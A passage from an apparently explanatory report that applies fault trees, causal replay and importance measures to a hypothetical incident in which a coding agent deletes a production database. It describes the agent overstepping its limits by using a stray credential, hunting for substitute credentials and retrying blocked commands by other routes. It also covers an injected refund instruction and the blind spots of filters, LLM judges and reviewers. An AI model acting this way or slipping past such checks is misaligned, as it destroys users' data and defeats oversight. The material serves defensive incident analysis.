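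Caltais and colleagues also prove that if every event in a minimal cut set occurred, each of those events is an actual cause under the original and updated definitions. When no two branches of a tree share an event, the converse also holds, so the investigator can identify the causes from the cut sets and the evidence. An event whose status is still open can therefore leave the causes uncertain. For example, the investigator can't tell whether L was a cause without knowing whether the workspace held a credential. If the events that occurred make up exactly one minimal cut set, every cause under the modified definition is a single event, and the but-for test finds them all, as in the first row of the table.

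Another of their results is more surprising. Two logically equivalent trees, with the same cut sets, can have different actual causes. The example is a lock on a waterway in Utrecht, where members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring an online doorbell when they see fish waiting. The operator can watch the camera too. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails or if both the public and the operator fail to act. An analyst could write this in two ways:

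```
1   electricity fails OR (public fails AND operator fails)
2   (electricity fails OR public fails) AND (electricity fails OR operator fails)
```

Suppose the electricity failed and nobody rang the bell, but the operator was watching. In version 1, the public's silence has no effect because the operator's presence keeps the bracket false. In version 2, the silence is an input to "electricity fails OR public fails", which is true, so the original definition counts the silence as a cause. The updated definition excludes it here, but still gives different causes for some other pairs of equivalent trees. The modified definition always gives equivalent trees the same causes.

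Caltais and colleagues regard the difference as a feature, because an intermediate event is supposed to be something real that might occur for a reason the analyst missed. That is a fair defence of version 1, where the bracket means "nobody alerted the lock", but nobody would look for "electricity fails OR public fails" in a record. An investigator who uses the original or updated definition should therefore give every intermediate event a real meaning and should not let software rearrange the tree first. Two analysts who disagree about the causes can check whether their trees differ only in layout.

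### When one cause pre-empts another

So far the two credentials have been interchangeable. Suppose the log shows that the agent used the granted credential and never opened the file containing the other. Most people would say that C caused the deletion and that L was an unused spare. This is pre-emption, in which one event causes an outcome before a second event that could also have caused it takes effect. A static tree cannot show this because C and L mean only that the agent had each credential. Both are still true, so the modified definition still gives {C, L}.

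The analyst can reword the events as "agent *used* the granted credential" (C) and "agent *used* the credential from its workspace" (L). Under this wording, only C occurred, so {C} is a cause by itself and L is not a cause, which fits the log. But the reworded tree also implies that withdrawing the granted credential would have prevented the deletion. That may be false, because an agent whose first credential doesn't work may look for another. The original wording errs the other way by implying that the agent would certainly have found and used the credential in its workspace.

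Halpern and Pearl's theory can handle this, but it needs the rule that the agent uses the workspace credential only if it does NOT use the granted one. A standard fault tree cannot contain that rule. The general form of the modified definition lets the investigator hold some facts as they actually were, in this case that the workspace credential was not used. With that fact fixed, removing the granted credential prevents the deletion, so C alone is the cause. The results of Caltais and colleagues cover only trees built from AND and OR, without timing.

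The questions "what caused this deletion?" and "what would have prevented it?" can therefore have different answers. The "used" wording is better for describing what happened, but "had" is safer for choosing repairs, because a spare credential starts to matter as soon as somebody withdraws the first one. Whether this agent would have looked for the spare depends on its behaviour and can't be worked out by logic alone.

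### Replaying the incident

The best way to tell which possible cause was the actual one is replay, which means running the agent again in the recorded situation with one condition changed. One run is rarely enough. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) points out that an agentic system can produce different outcomes from the same initial conditions. Whether the agent would have deleted the database without a given condition may therefore have no yes-or-no answer, and the investigator has to compare how often it does so with and without that condition.

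The investigators still don't know why the agent mistook production for the test database. Suppose they recover the tool's output and find that it didn't name the database. Using a copy of the database, they restore everything to the moment before the agent read that output and let the agent continue 100 times. It issues the destructive command in 60 runs. They then add the name to the output, change nothing else, and run it another 100 times, and it issues the command in six. These numbers are invented, but a result like this would make the missing name a cause in the sense that matters here, because it raised the rate from 6% to 60%. Both rates are far above the 1% for event A because A covers every task, while the replays start from a situation that was already dangerous.

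Unchanged runs are needed for comparison because a failed run can succeed when replayed without any change. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored failed runs of agents doing simulated office work, repeated the agent's original action at a randomly chosen step, and let the agent continue. It succeeded 27.7% of the time. An investigator who made a useless change to such a run and tried it once would have had a better than one in four chance of seeing the run succeed.

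Replay can fail in the same way as the but-for test. If the agent reliably finds whichever credential remains, withdrawing only C or only L doesn't change the deletion rate. Somebody who ran only those two comparisons would conclude that the credentials played no part in the deletions. Adding runs with both withdrawn fixes this by testing the set {C, L} from the modified definition. The runs without C also settle the question about the spare, since they show how often the agent looks for it.

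Often the investigator doesn't know which step to test. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that keeps the agent's actions up to a chosen step, has the model choose that step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times for each step and compares the rates of bad outcomes. Choosing an early step again also reruns everything after it, so a harmless early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. In one example, a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and then issues it. The decision is the step to find, since the refund call only carries it out.

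Some harms occur only when two steps both go wrong, like the inputs of an AND gate. Correcting either step alone removes the harm, so each seems fully responsible and their effects add up to about 2. Shah treats this as double-counting and divides the credit with the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In a synthetic case with a known answer, two equally responsible steps received 0.44 and 0.45, which together come close to the true total of 0.91. Such shares may be a fair way to divide blame, but they could mislead someone choosing a repair. A share of one half suggests that fixing that step would prevent only half the harm, when it would have prevented all of it. Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases.

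### What has to be frozen

The comparison is only as reliable as the investigator's control over everything else. The model version and settings, the full prompt, what the agent has read and written so far, and the tools' responses all have to stay the same. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) sorts these into the state of the environment, the state of the running program, and the history the agent sees.

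Investigators can easily overlook part of the program's state when they replay a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. They restored each state several times and continued with a fixed script in place of a model, to rule out variation from the model. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched the original. An investigator who compared the replays only with one another would have missed the error, as would one who compared only final grades, which never changed. Nobody has measured how much such errors affect an agent with a real model.

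Liu and Lu (2026) found something similar in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* when they replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Under the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the original printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did. Most of the gap came from trivial differences in printed text, such as the expiry time in a login token. When they compared only database changes and test results, the counts were 66 and 70.

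One of Liu and Lu's cases, though, is a concern for anyone investigating a credential. Two reconstructions of the same run passed all the checks, but one had used 20 different login tokens and the other a single token throughout. After Liu and Lu logged out of the current session, the first token from the run could still write data in one reconstruction but was rejected in the other. A replay of the database deletion could go wrong in the same way, matching everything on the screen but giving the wrong answer about whether the agent could still have got in.

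Changing the agent's history needs care as well. If the investigator deletes a misleading sentence, the history also becomes shorter, which may affect the agent by itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of change that earlier studies have used:

- repair the error;
- attribute the same words to a different source;
- substitute harmless text of the same length;
- insert an error where there was none.

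Changing the apparent source of a statement can have a large effect. In one cited experiment, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly flag a wrong claim when the same words no longer appeared as their own earlier thought. If the coding agent wrote "this is the test copy, safe to delete", the investigator could attribute that sentence to a tool and see whether the agent now checks it. None of these edits undoes what the agent has already done to its environment, so if an earlier error also changed files, the replay has to begin before that error.

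Investigators sometimes cannot freeze everything, most obviously when the agent uses live tools, since nobody should rerun a deletion against a real production system. Recorded tool responses help only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If the changed condition leads it to make different calls, there are no recorded responses for them, and the investigator needs a working copy of the system. *CausalFlow* (2026), another method for testing repairs, reruns a task where possible and otherwise has a language model estimate the outcome, as it does for web browsing. Such an estimate could justify marking a branch "supported", but hardly "confirmed".

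The model can also make an incident hard to replay. According to Shah, rounding and the way a provider groups requests cause models on its servers to vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model always pick its most likely output. A single local model with a fixed random seed produced identical outputs each time. If the provider has replaced the model since the incident, the replays test a different agent, and their results may not apply to the one that caused it.

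When exact replay is unavailable, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend repeated runs to show that restored and live runs behave alike, within a margin fixed in advance. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but after an incident the investigator has only one live run. The best available check is probably whether the unchanged replays ever reproduce the harm. If hundreds of them don't, either the incident was a rare accident or something important wasn't frozen, and the investigator may be unable to tell which.

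### Finding the faulty step automatically

All this takes time, so researchers have tried giving a language model the transcript of a failed run and asking which agent or step was responsible. Most of this work began with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, labeled with the agent and step at fault. The first reported accuracies for identifying the step at fault were 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). *AgenTracer* reported that the accuracy of reasoning models of that time was generally below 10%. Its own small model, trained on labels from replays and deliberately inserted errors, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%.

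Newer models have not done much better. *ReCast* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on Who&When and a later benchmark, TraceElephant. When the models went through the runs step by step, they named the right step in about 11% to 32% of cases. None of the three is a flagship model, so stronger ones may do better.

The labels may be partly responsible for the poor results. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible attributions, and that earlier findings of poor performance are largely due to limitations of the benchmarks. Fault-tree analysis makes this plausible, because the deletion had at least four causes and a benchmark with a single correct answer would accept only one of them.

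High scores can also mislead. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step as the cause was right in 67% to 96% of cases on the benchmark data they examined. They also built a set of 596 failed customer-service runs and used replay to look for a step after which success was no longer possible. They found such a step in only 66 runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. On the 66 runs with such a step, the last-step rule did about as well as chance. Deleting a database is more like those 66 runs than the rest, so a tool's overall score may be a poor guide to how it would do on such an incident.

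*Who&When Pro*, the successor to Who&When, avoids doubtful labels by creating the failures. Its pipeline exactly replays the beginning of a successful run and then injects one error, so the faulty step is known. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. However, cues other than the error itself sometimes make the faulty step easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step separately. On 311 runs from one agent system, the classifier found the injected error every time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it 56% to 59% of the time. In all but one of those runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. Xu and Gao also fine-tuned models on the labels. These models scored almost 100%, but adding plausible reasoning to the later steps lowered their scores by 31 to 99 percentage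 points.

Their results for AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected errors with natural ones, are more relevant to real incidents. A similar word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each scored 50.3% overall. The classifier did better on injected errors (65.7% to 48.1%) but much worse on natural ones (20.0% to 54.5%). Domain may explain some of this difference, since all the coding failures in the set were injected. Still, a company choosing such a tool should ask how it performs on natural errors.

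In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis use no labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The program restores the run to that point, applies the action, and lets the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate minus the success rate when the agent's original action is repeated at the same step. Of 13 models tested on 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a gain of 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

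In one of those runs, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Nine models proposed sending a new email at step 43, and with that change the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five without it. Another model proposed a different refund at step 42. With that change the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes in five without it. This diagnosis was one step off, and comparing it with a label would not have shown that acting on it made the outcome worse.

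As Canale and Soulis acknowledge, a repair can work without being made at the cause. A late correction can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier. For now, these tools are best used to suggest candidate events for the tree, which the investigator then tests by replay. They are also limited to events in the transcript, which for the deleted database are mostly event A and the events beneath it. The engineer granted the credential during an urgent repair before the run began, so a tool that must select one of the agent's steps will never select that decision.

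## Choosing which branch to change

The company needs to know how much each change would lower the probability of a deletion by any route in the tree, because the next deletion may happen differently from the last. Some changes, such as permanently withdrawing the granted credential, remove an event and the cut sets that contain it. Others, such as a better filter, only make an event less likely.

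A change can also add a condition under an AND gate. Suppose the database refuses to delete anything while its deletion protection is on. A new event G, "deletion protection is off", then joins both cut sets. If G has a probability of 0.2, the probability of a deletion, P(T), falls from 0.00012 to 0.000024. But if the production credential lets the agent switch the protection off itself, the new condition may lower P(T) very little.

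The position of a condition in the tree also matters. Suppose a manager has to approve deletions and refuses half of the destructive ones. If the rule covers every deletion, P(T) halves to 0.00006. If it covers only deletions that use the granted credential, it effectively halves C but leaves L unchanged, and P(T) falls to 0.0000725.

The same problem affects any repair below an OR gate, because closing one input leaves the others open. Removing C leaves 21% of the risk, and removing L leaves 83%. Closing one input helps less as the number of inputs grows. If ten credentials each turned up in 5% of tasks, the agent would have at least one of them in 40% of tasks, and withdrawing one would lower that to 37%. A repair to F or H covers every credential.

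### Importance measures

Importance measures put numbers on these differences. Three are common, and they answer different questions about the same event.

Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if the basic event is certain, minus its probability if the basic event is impossible:

C: 0.0005 − 0.000025 = 0.000475

L: 0.0005 − 0.0001 = 0.0004

This is the rate at which P(T) changes with the event's probability, so lowering C's probability by 0.1 would lower P(T) by 0.0000475. As Rausand points out in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability, the measure does not depend on how likely the event itself is. C and L therefore get similar scores even though C is four times as likely.

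An event's Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing it occurred, given that the top event occurred. For C it is 0.0001 / 0.00012, or about 0.83, and for L it is 0.000025 / 0.00012, or about 0.21. The two values add up to slightly more than 1 because a deletion with both credentials present counts towards each.

Risk reduction worth is the current probability of the top event divided by its probability if the basic event were impossible. It is 0.00012 / 0.000025 = 4.8 for C and 0.00012 / 0.0001 = 1.2 for L. Rausand recommends using it to set an upper limit on the benefit of a proposed improvement. Better management of the company's granted credentials alone can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 4.8.

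| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: destructive command | 0.01 | 0.012 | 1 | no limit |
| C: granted credential | 0.2 | 0.000475 | 0.83 | 4.8 |
| L: credential in workspace | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| F: filter misses command | 0.1 | 0.0012 | 1 | no limit |
| H: no person stops it | 0.5 | 0.00024 | 1 | no limit |

Analysts who quote these figures should give the formula, because definitions vary. Stamatelatos and colleagues define risk reduction worth as the decrease in probability, which is 0.000095 for C. Rausand describes a measure similar to Fussell-Vesely, called criticality importance, which counts only the failures that repairing the component would have undone. It is 0.79 for C and 0.17 for L. These are the shares of deletions in which each credential would pass the but-for test. The remaining 4% of deletions are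 overdetermined.

The table is not much help in choosing between A, F and H, because all three belong to every cut set. Making any one of them impossible would prevent every deletion, but nobody can build a perfect filter. Birnbaum importance ranks A far above the other two, even though halving the probability of either A or H would halve P(T). A ranks so high mostly because it is the rarest, so a reduction of 0.001 is a tenth of A's probability but only a five-hundredth of H's.

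The measure Rausand calls credible improvement potential is more useful for a decision. The analyst replaces the event's probability with one that a real repair could achieve, then recalculates the probability of the top event.

### Three repairs that look alike

Suppose the company is considering three repairs. It could buy a filter that misses one destructive command in 50 instead of one in ten. It could withdraw the granted credential. Or it could widen human review so that people miss one destructive command in ten instead of one in two.

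Better filter: 0.01 × 0.24 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.000024

No granted credential: 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.000025

Wider review: 0.01 × 0.24 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000024

Each would make deletions about five times rarer, from one every eight days to about one every 40. The differences between them are far too small to be meaningful. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past fault trees, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability. Importance scores also tend to differ by orders of magnitude, so rough data are usually good enough to rank them, though clearly not in this example.

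The 0.01 for A is the hardest figure to obtain, but the choice between these repairs doesn't depend on it, because it multiplies all three results equally. If the true figure were 0.001, every result would be ten times lower and the comparison would be the same. The company would still need A to predict how many deletions it will have.

The important assumption behind all three calculations is that changing one event leaves the others as they were. Stamatelatos and colleagues state that the analyst holds all other probabilities constant when calculating risk reduction worth or Birnbaum importance. The assumption can fail if two safeguards share a weakness, or if the agent or the people around it respond to the repair.

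### Common causes

The figure of 0.1 for wider review could come from a trial in which reviewers missed one in ten destructive commands. But reviewers affect the outcome only when the filter has missed a command. If they trust the filter, they might miss 40% of those commands. P(T) would then be 0.01 × 0.24 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.000096, a reduction of 20% instead of 80%.

The trial could still have been accurate, because reviewers who miss 40% of what the filter passed and about 7% of everything else miss 10% overall. But it measured the overall miss rate, when the fault tree needed the rate for what the filter passed.

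An analyst can add this dependence to the tree as an event of its own:

```
H   no person stops a command the filter missed       0.4
└── OR
    ├── X   reviewer trusts the filter's verdict      0.33
    └── R   reviewer checks the command but errs      0.1
```

Engineers often summarise a common cause with a beta factor, the conditional probability that whatever defeats one safeguard also defeats the others. In this example the beta factor is X, or about one third. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the usual practice of trying a deliberately high value first and looking for a more accurate one only if the top event is sensitive to it. P(T) is very sensitive to it here, since the wider review would achieve nothing at a beta factor of about 0.44. Drawing X as an event also suggests a simple change that wasn't on the list, having reviewers judge commands without knowing the filter's decision.

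Safety engineers have known for decades that redundant parts can fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, recounts an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. In it, programs that people had written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. A later study repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents and again found substantial common failures. In another study, a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

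Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each have a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on AI agents miss the same dangerous actions. The test set contained 560 actions that a check should have blocked. Yang compared a layer of 174 text-matching rules with several language models acting as judges. One judge missed 59 of the actions. A second judge also missed 59, and about half of those (29) were ones the first had missed. The rules missed only seven of the first judge's 59, or 12%, which is close to the 13.4% they missed overall.

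Adding a second judge helped much less than its own miss rate suggested. When escalating an action to a person did not count as stopping it, Yang found that two judges performed as well as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge performed as well as 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different vendors helped little. Yang could not tell how much of the overlap in the judges' misses arose because some actions are hard to judge. That may not matter much to a company choosing a repair, since the second judge adds little either way.

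The results also complicate the case for a better filter. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the rule layer combined with any three judges caught no more than before, because the judges were already catching those actions. If the better filter in the example mostly catches commands that reviewers would have stopped anyway, it will also reduce P(T) by less than calculated. That shortfall is limited, though, because the new filter misses only 2% of destructive commands. Even if reviewers stopped none of those, P(T) would be 0.01 × 0.24 × 0.02 = 0.000048.

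That limit holds only if the 2% is right for the commands the agent actually issues. Yang's rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the test collections and 52.9% in a third, which covered cloud and identity systems that the rules weren't written for. Nobody in these tests was trying to evade the checks. Yang warns that the apparent near-independence of rules and judges doesn't protect against an attacker who looks for actions that both would miss. Yang also cautions that failing to detect a correlation in the tests doesn't prove there was none.

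One of the judges often answered "review", which passes the decision to a person, instead of "block". Its miss rate was 1.4% if those answers counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. In the database example, an escalated command can still lead to a deletion if nobody reads the escalation. An analyst who leaves escalated commands out of F therefore has to include them in H.

### When the agent finds another way

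Withdrawing the granted credential has a different weakness. The calculation keeps L at 0.05, the chance of a credential being in the workspace when the agent often had one already. Without C, the agent may search more widely for something that works. Engineers may also leave more credentials in the workspace because tasks that used to succeed now fail. If the agent gets another credential in 15% of tasks, P(T) is 0.01 × 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.000075, three times the predicted figure.

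This substitution of routes is a risk whenever a repair closes one input of an OR gate. The repair becomes useless once L reaches 0.24, because the agent then has a credential as often as it did before the repair. The importance measures do not account for this. C's risk reduction worth of 4.8 assumes that L stays the same, and if L rises to 0.15, the actual improvement is a factor of 1.6.

Substitution can also undermine a filter, because an agent whose command is blocked may try a different command with the same effect. If it makes five attempts and the better filter misses each with probability 0.02, at least one gets through 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). The old filter would let at least one through 41% of the time, so the better filter is still a big improvement, but the risk with either is much higher than the tree shows. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which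 they may not be. If the company stopped the task after the first blocked command, the agent couldn't try again.

| Repair | P(T) if nothing else changes | Less favourable assumption | P(T) under that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better filter | 0.000024 | reviewers stop none of the commands it misses | 0.000048 |
| No granted credential | 0.000025 | agent finds another credential in 15% of tasks | 0.000075 |
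| Wider review | 0.000024 | reviewers miss 40% of what the filter passed | 0.000096 |

On these assumptions the better filter is the safest choice, but different assumptions could easily favour another repair, for example if the filter did badly on unfamiliar commands. The analysis is more useful for showing what to test. The company should test reviewers on commands that the filter missed before relying on wider review, and should replay the task without the credential to see what the agent does before relying on its withdrawal.

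The company could also address both routes by withdrawing the granted credential and cleaning up its workspaces. If the agent then finds a credential in only 1% of tasks, P(T) falls to 0.000005, which is lower than any of the three repairs achieves, even under the favourable assumptions.

### Measuring a control as a ratio

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose measuring a control's effectiveness by dividing the probability of a catastrophe within a given period without the control by the probability with it. This measure is close to risk reduction worth, and a result above 1 means the control helps. In the database example, the three repairs score 5, 4.8 and 5 under the favourable assumptions, and 2.5, 1.6 and 1.25 under the less favourable ones.

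Their model differs from a fault tree mainly in how it calculates probabilities. It is a Markov chain, in which the system moves at random between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic, at rates that depend on the controls. The model can therefore account for the benefit of a control that contains a problem faster, which a standard fault tree can't do because it leaves out time. They then multiply factors such as threat frequency and severity to get a risk score, and divide that score by the control's effectiveness.

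When several controls act on the same path, Karim and colleagues say that the analyst can multiply their scores as an approximation if their effects are separate, but must model overlapping controls jointly to avoid double counting. In the example, multiplying the scores of the better filter and the wider review gives 25. If reviewers still miss 40% of what the better filter passes, the two controls together reduce P(T) by a factor of only 6.25, to 0.0000192.

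The paper's numbers deserve little weight. For a warehouse robot, the controls have an effectiveness of 1.53 and leave a 51% chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds. For an agent that processes bank loans, the figures are 1.34 and 22% over the same period, which is strangely short for a workflow that includes human review. Karim and colleagues assigned the parameters rather than measuring them, and they say the risk scores are not calibrated to money or physical loss and support only comparisons. Even comparisons are only as reliable as the transition rates used to make them, so for now the proposal is a consistent way to define a control's effect rather than evidence about any particular control.

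### Can a tree describe a system that adapts?

A more general objection to all of these calculations is that an agent, an attacker or an employee in a hurry might look for another route when one is blocked, unlike water stopped by a closed valve. Each repair can then change the probabilities of the other events and open routes that are not in the tree. If so, the numbers are least reliable for predicting what will happen after the change, which is what the company wants to know.

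*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why classical probabilistic risk assessment, the tradition that includes fault trees, is hard to apply to frontier AI systems. The classical approach assumes that analysts can specify most ways of failing in advance. This works for nuclear plants and spacecraft because engineers know their parts and operating conditions well. Frontier AI systems have general-purpose capabilities and work in open-ended environments, their errors can be hard to notice, and their decisions are difficult to inspect. The paper concludes that the classical assumption is a poor fit for these systems "without significant adaptation".

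One adaptation is to use ranges. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework, which one of them helped develop, that reports ranges of risk with the assumptions written down instead of single probabilities from past failure data. For the database, the company could report 0.000024 to 0.000048 for the better filter and 0.000024 to 0.000096 for the wider review. Because these ranges overlap, the company can't choose between the two changes on these estimates alone.

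Another option is to model the dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each one's probability can depend on others. For example, "reviewer approves" can have one probability when the filter has passed a command and another when there was no filter. Analysts can also update the estimates as test results and incidents come in. Jackson and colleagues caution that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for them. A network for five events is easy to compute, but analysts still have to obtain probabilities such as the 0.4.

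The company should also redraw the tree after every repair. Once the granted credential is gone, the old tree no longer describes the system, and the analyst has to ask again how the agent could get a credential. The new tree will show substitution as soon as anyone has evidence of it, though that may be only after another incident.

These replies are fairly convincing for a narrow top event after an incident, but Jackson and colleagues are mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where the routes are far more varied than the ways to delete one database. The replies don't solve the problem of unforeseen routes, though the position of a repair in the tree can help with that.

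Suppose the agent could also obtain a credential from another internal service in 5% of tasks, and the analyst missed this. Withdrawing the granted credential would then leave P(T) at about 0.000049, nearly twice the prediction. The better filter would still make deletions five times rarer, because it applies however the agent gets a credential. Analysts who doubt that a tree is complete should therefore give some preference to repairs above its OR gates.

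### Strong and weak repairs

Two repairs with the same calculated effect may not last equally well. To account for this, hospitals can use the "action hierarchy" in *RCA2*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide to investigating patient-safety incidents. The hierarchy sorts corrective actions largely by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed it in 2001 from a hierarchy of controls that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

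| Strength | Hospital examples | Probable equivalents for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | tubing that only fits the correct connector; removing unnecessary steps | withdrawing the credential; a database that can't be deleted from the agent's account |
| Intermediate | software alerts; lighter workloads; two nurses calculating a dose independently | a better filter; fewer requests per reviewer; a reviewer who doesn't see the filter's verdict |
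| Weaker | warnings; training; new policies; one person checking another's calculation | a written rule for engineers; an instruction in the agent's prompt; a reviewer who sees the filter's verdict |

The equivalents in the last column are an interpretation, since the guide is about hospitals. An instruction in a prompt doesn't rely on human memory, but it resembles a policy in that nothing enforces it.

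The guide classes having two nurses each work out the dose as an intermediate action, and having a second person review the first one's calculation as a weaker action. The guide's table doesn't explain the difference, but a common cause would, because the reviewer has already seen an answer and may be inclined to accept it. This fits the earlier calculation well, since the 0.4 there was based on the same inclination.

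IHI recommends at least one stronger or intermediate action after every investigation. Training and policy changes are often necessary but are unlikely to be enough on their own. This is also a good rule for AI incidents, where investigators may be tempted to stop after updating the agent's instructions.

The hierarchy can't replace the tree, though, because it ranks actions without regard to the branch they affect. Making it technically impossible to store credentials in a workspace would rank as a strong action, but L's risk reduction worth is 1.2, so it would prevent only one deletion in six. The company could use the tree to find the branches worth changing and the hierarchy to choose between ways of changing them. A strong action on one input of an OR gate can still lead to substitution.

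### The cost in lost usefulness

The calculations so far ignore what is given up to reduce risk. In AI safety, this loss is sometimes called a "safety tax". Dung and Mai define the term broadly and say that the main loss is often performance. They also point out that a higher tax gives people a stronger incentive to avoid it. Their extreme example is a proposal to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010, which would prevent catastrophes but which many developers would ignore.

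For the coding agent, suppose 5% of its 1,000 daily tasks need access to the production database. Withdrawing the credential sends 50 tasks a day back to engineers and, on the favourable assumptions, prevents about one deletion every ten and a half days. Engineers would therefore take on roughly 530 tasks for each deletion prevented. That may be worthwhile if a deletion leaves customers without service for a day, but may not be if a backup restores everything in minutes.

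If the better filter wrongly stops 1% of tasks, it interrupts about 100 tasks per deletion prevented. Adding more filters raises that number, because a destructive command gets through only if every filter misses it, while any one filter can stop a harmless task. Two filters that each wrongly stop 2% of tasks will together wrongly stop almost 4% if their errors are independent.

The extra work can also undo the repair. Engineers who get 50 extra tasks a day have a good reason to paste a credential into the agent's workspace as a temporary fix, which is one way L could rise from 0.05 to 0.15. A company that withdraws the credential should therefore offer another way to do those 50 tasks, such as a credential that can read and update the database but can't delete it.

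## Tightening a guardrail

So far we have treated a better filter only as a lower value of F, the chance that the filter misses a destructive command. Lowering F in practice is harder than assuming a lower value, and many things that people call guardrails don't affect F at all.

"Guardrail" can mean an instruction in the prompt, a tendency to refuse that the model learned in training, or a check outside the model. An instruction or a trained tendency works only if the model behaves as intended, whereas an outside check is separate software that can stop an action whatever the model does. Only the outside check is a guardrail in the strict sense. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI trains the model to obey policy in every mode, but in Full Access mode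 nothing on the user's computer enforces that policy.

In the tree for the deleted database, instructions and trained tendencies belong under A, because they make the agent less likely to issue the command. If the company adds "never delete production data" to the prompt, an agent that mistakes production for the test database will still delete it, so the instruction fails for the same reason as the model. "Ask before deleting any database" is better because it applies whichever database the agent thinks it is deleting. But the agent may still fail to ask at the fortieth step of a long task, whether it was instructed or trained to do so.

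The outside check is F. It helps most when it fails for different reasons from the agent, as a fixed rule in the database software probably would. But many outside checks are language models too, and may make the same mistakes as the agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check for Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and the tool output because attackers can plant instructions there.

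This makes the classifier more independent of the agent, but not completely. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A vague request to "clean up" something can mislead the agent and the classifier in the same way. In a fault tree, the vague request would be a common cause of A and F.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

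A check's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Many checks give each action a score for how dangerous it looks and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones.

The false alarms add up because nearly all actions are harmless. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 harmless actions and 100 dangerous ones a day, and the check has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 10%:

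Wrongful blocks: 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000

Correct blocks: 100 × 0.9 = 90

Fewer than two blocks in 100 are correct. Anyone who reviews them will see mostly mistakes and may start overriding them without checking them.

Anthropic's classifier illustrates how many harmless actions a tighter guardrail can block. Its quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks only what the first flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. At the volumes above, removing the second stage would catch about ten more dangerous actions a day and wrongly block 81,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 8,000 for each extra dangerous one caught.

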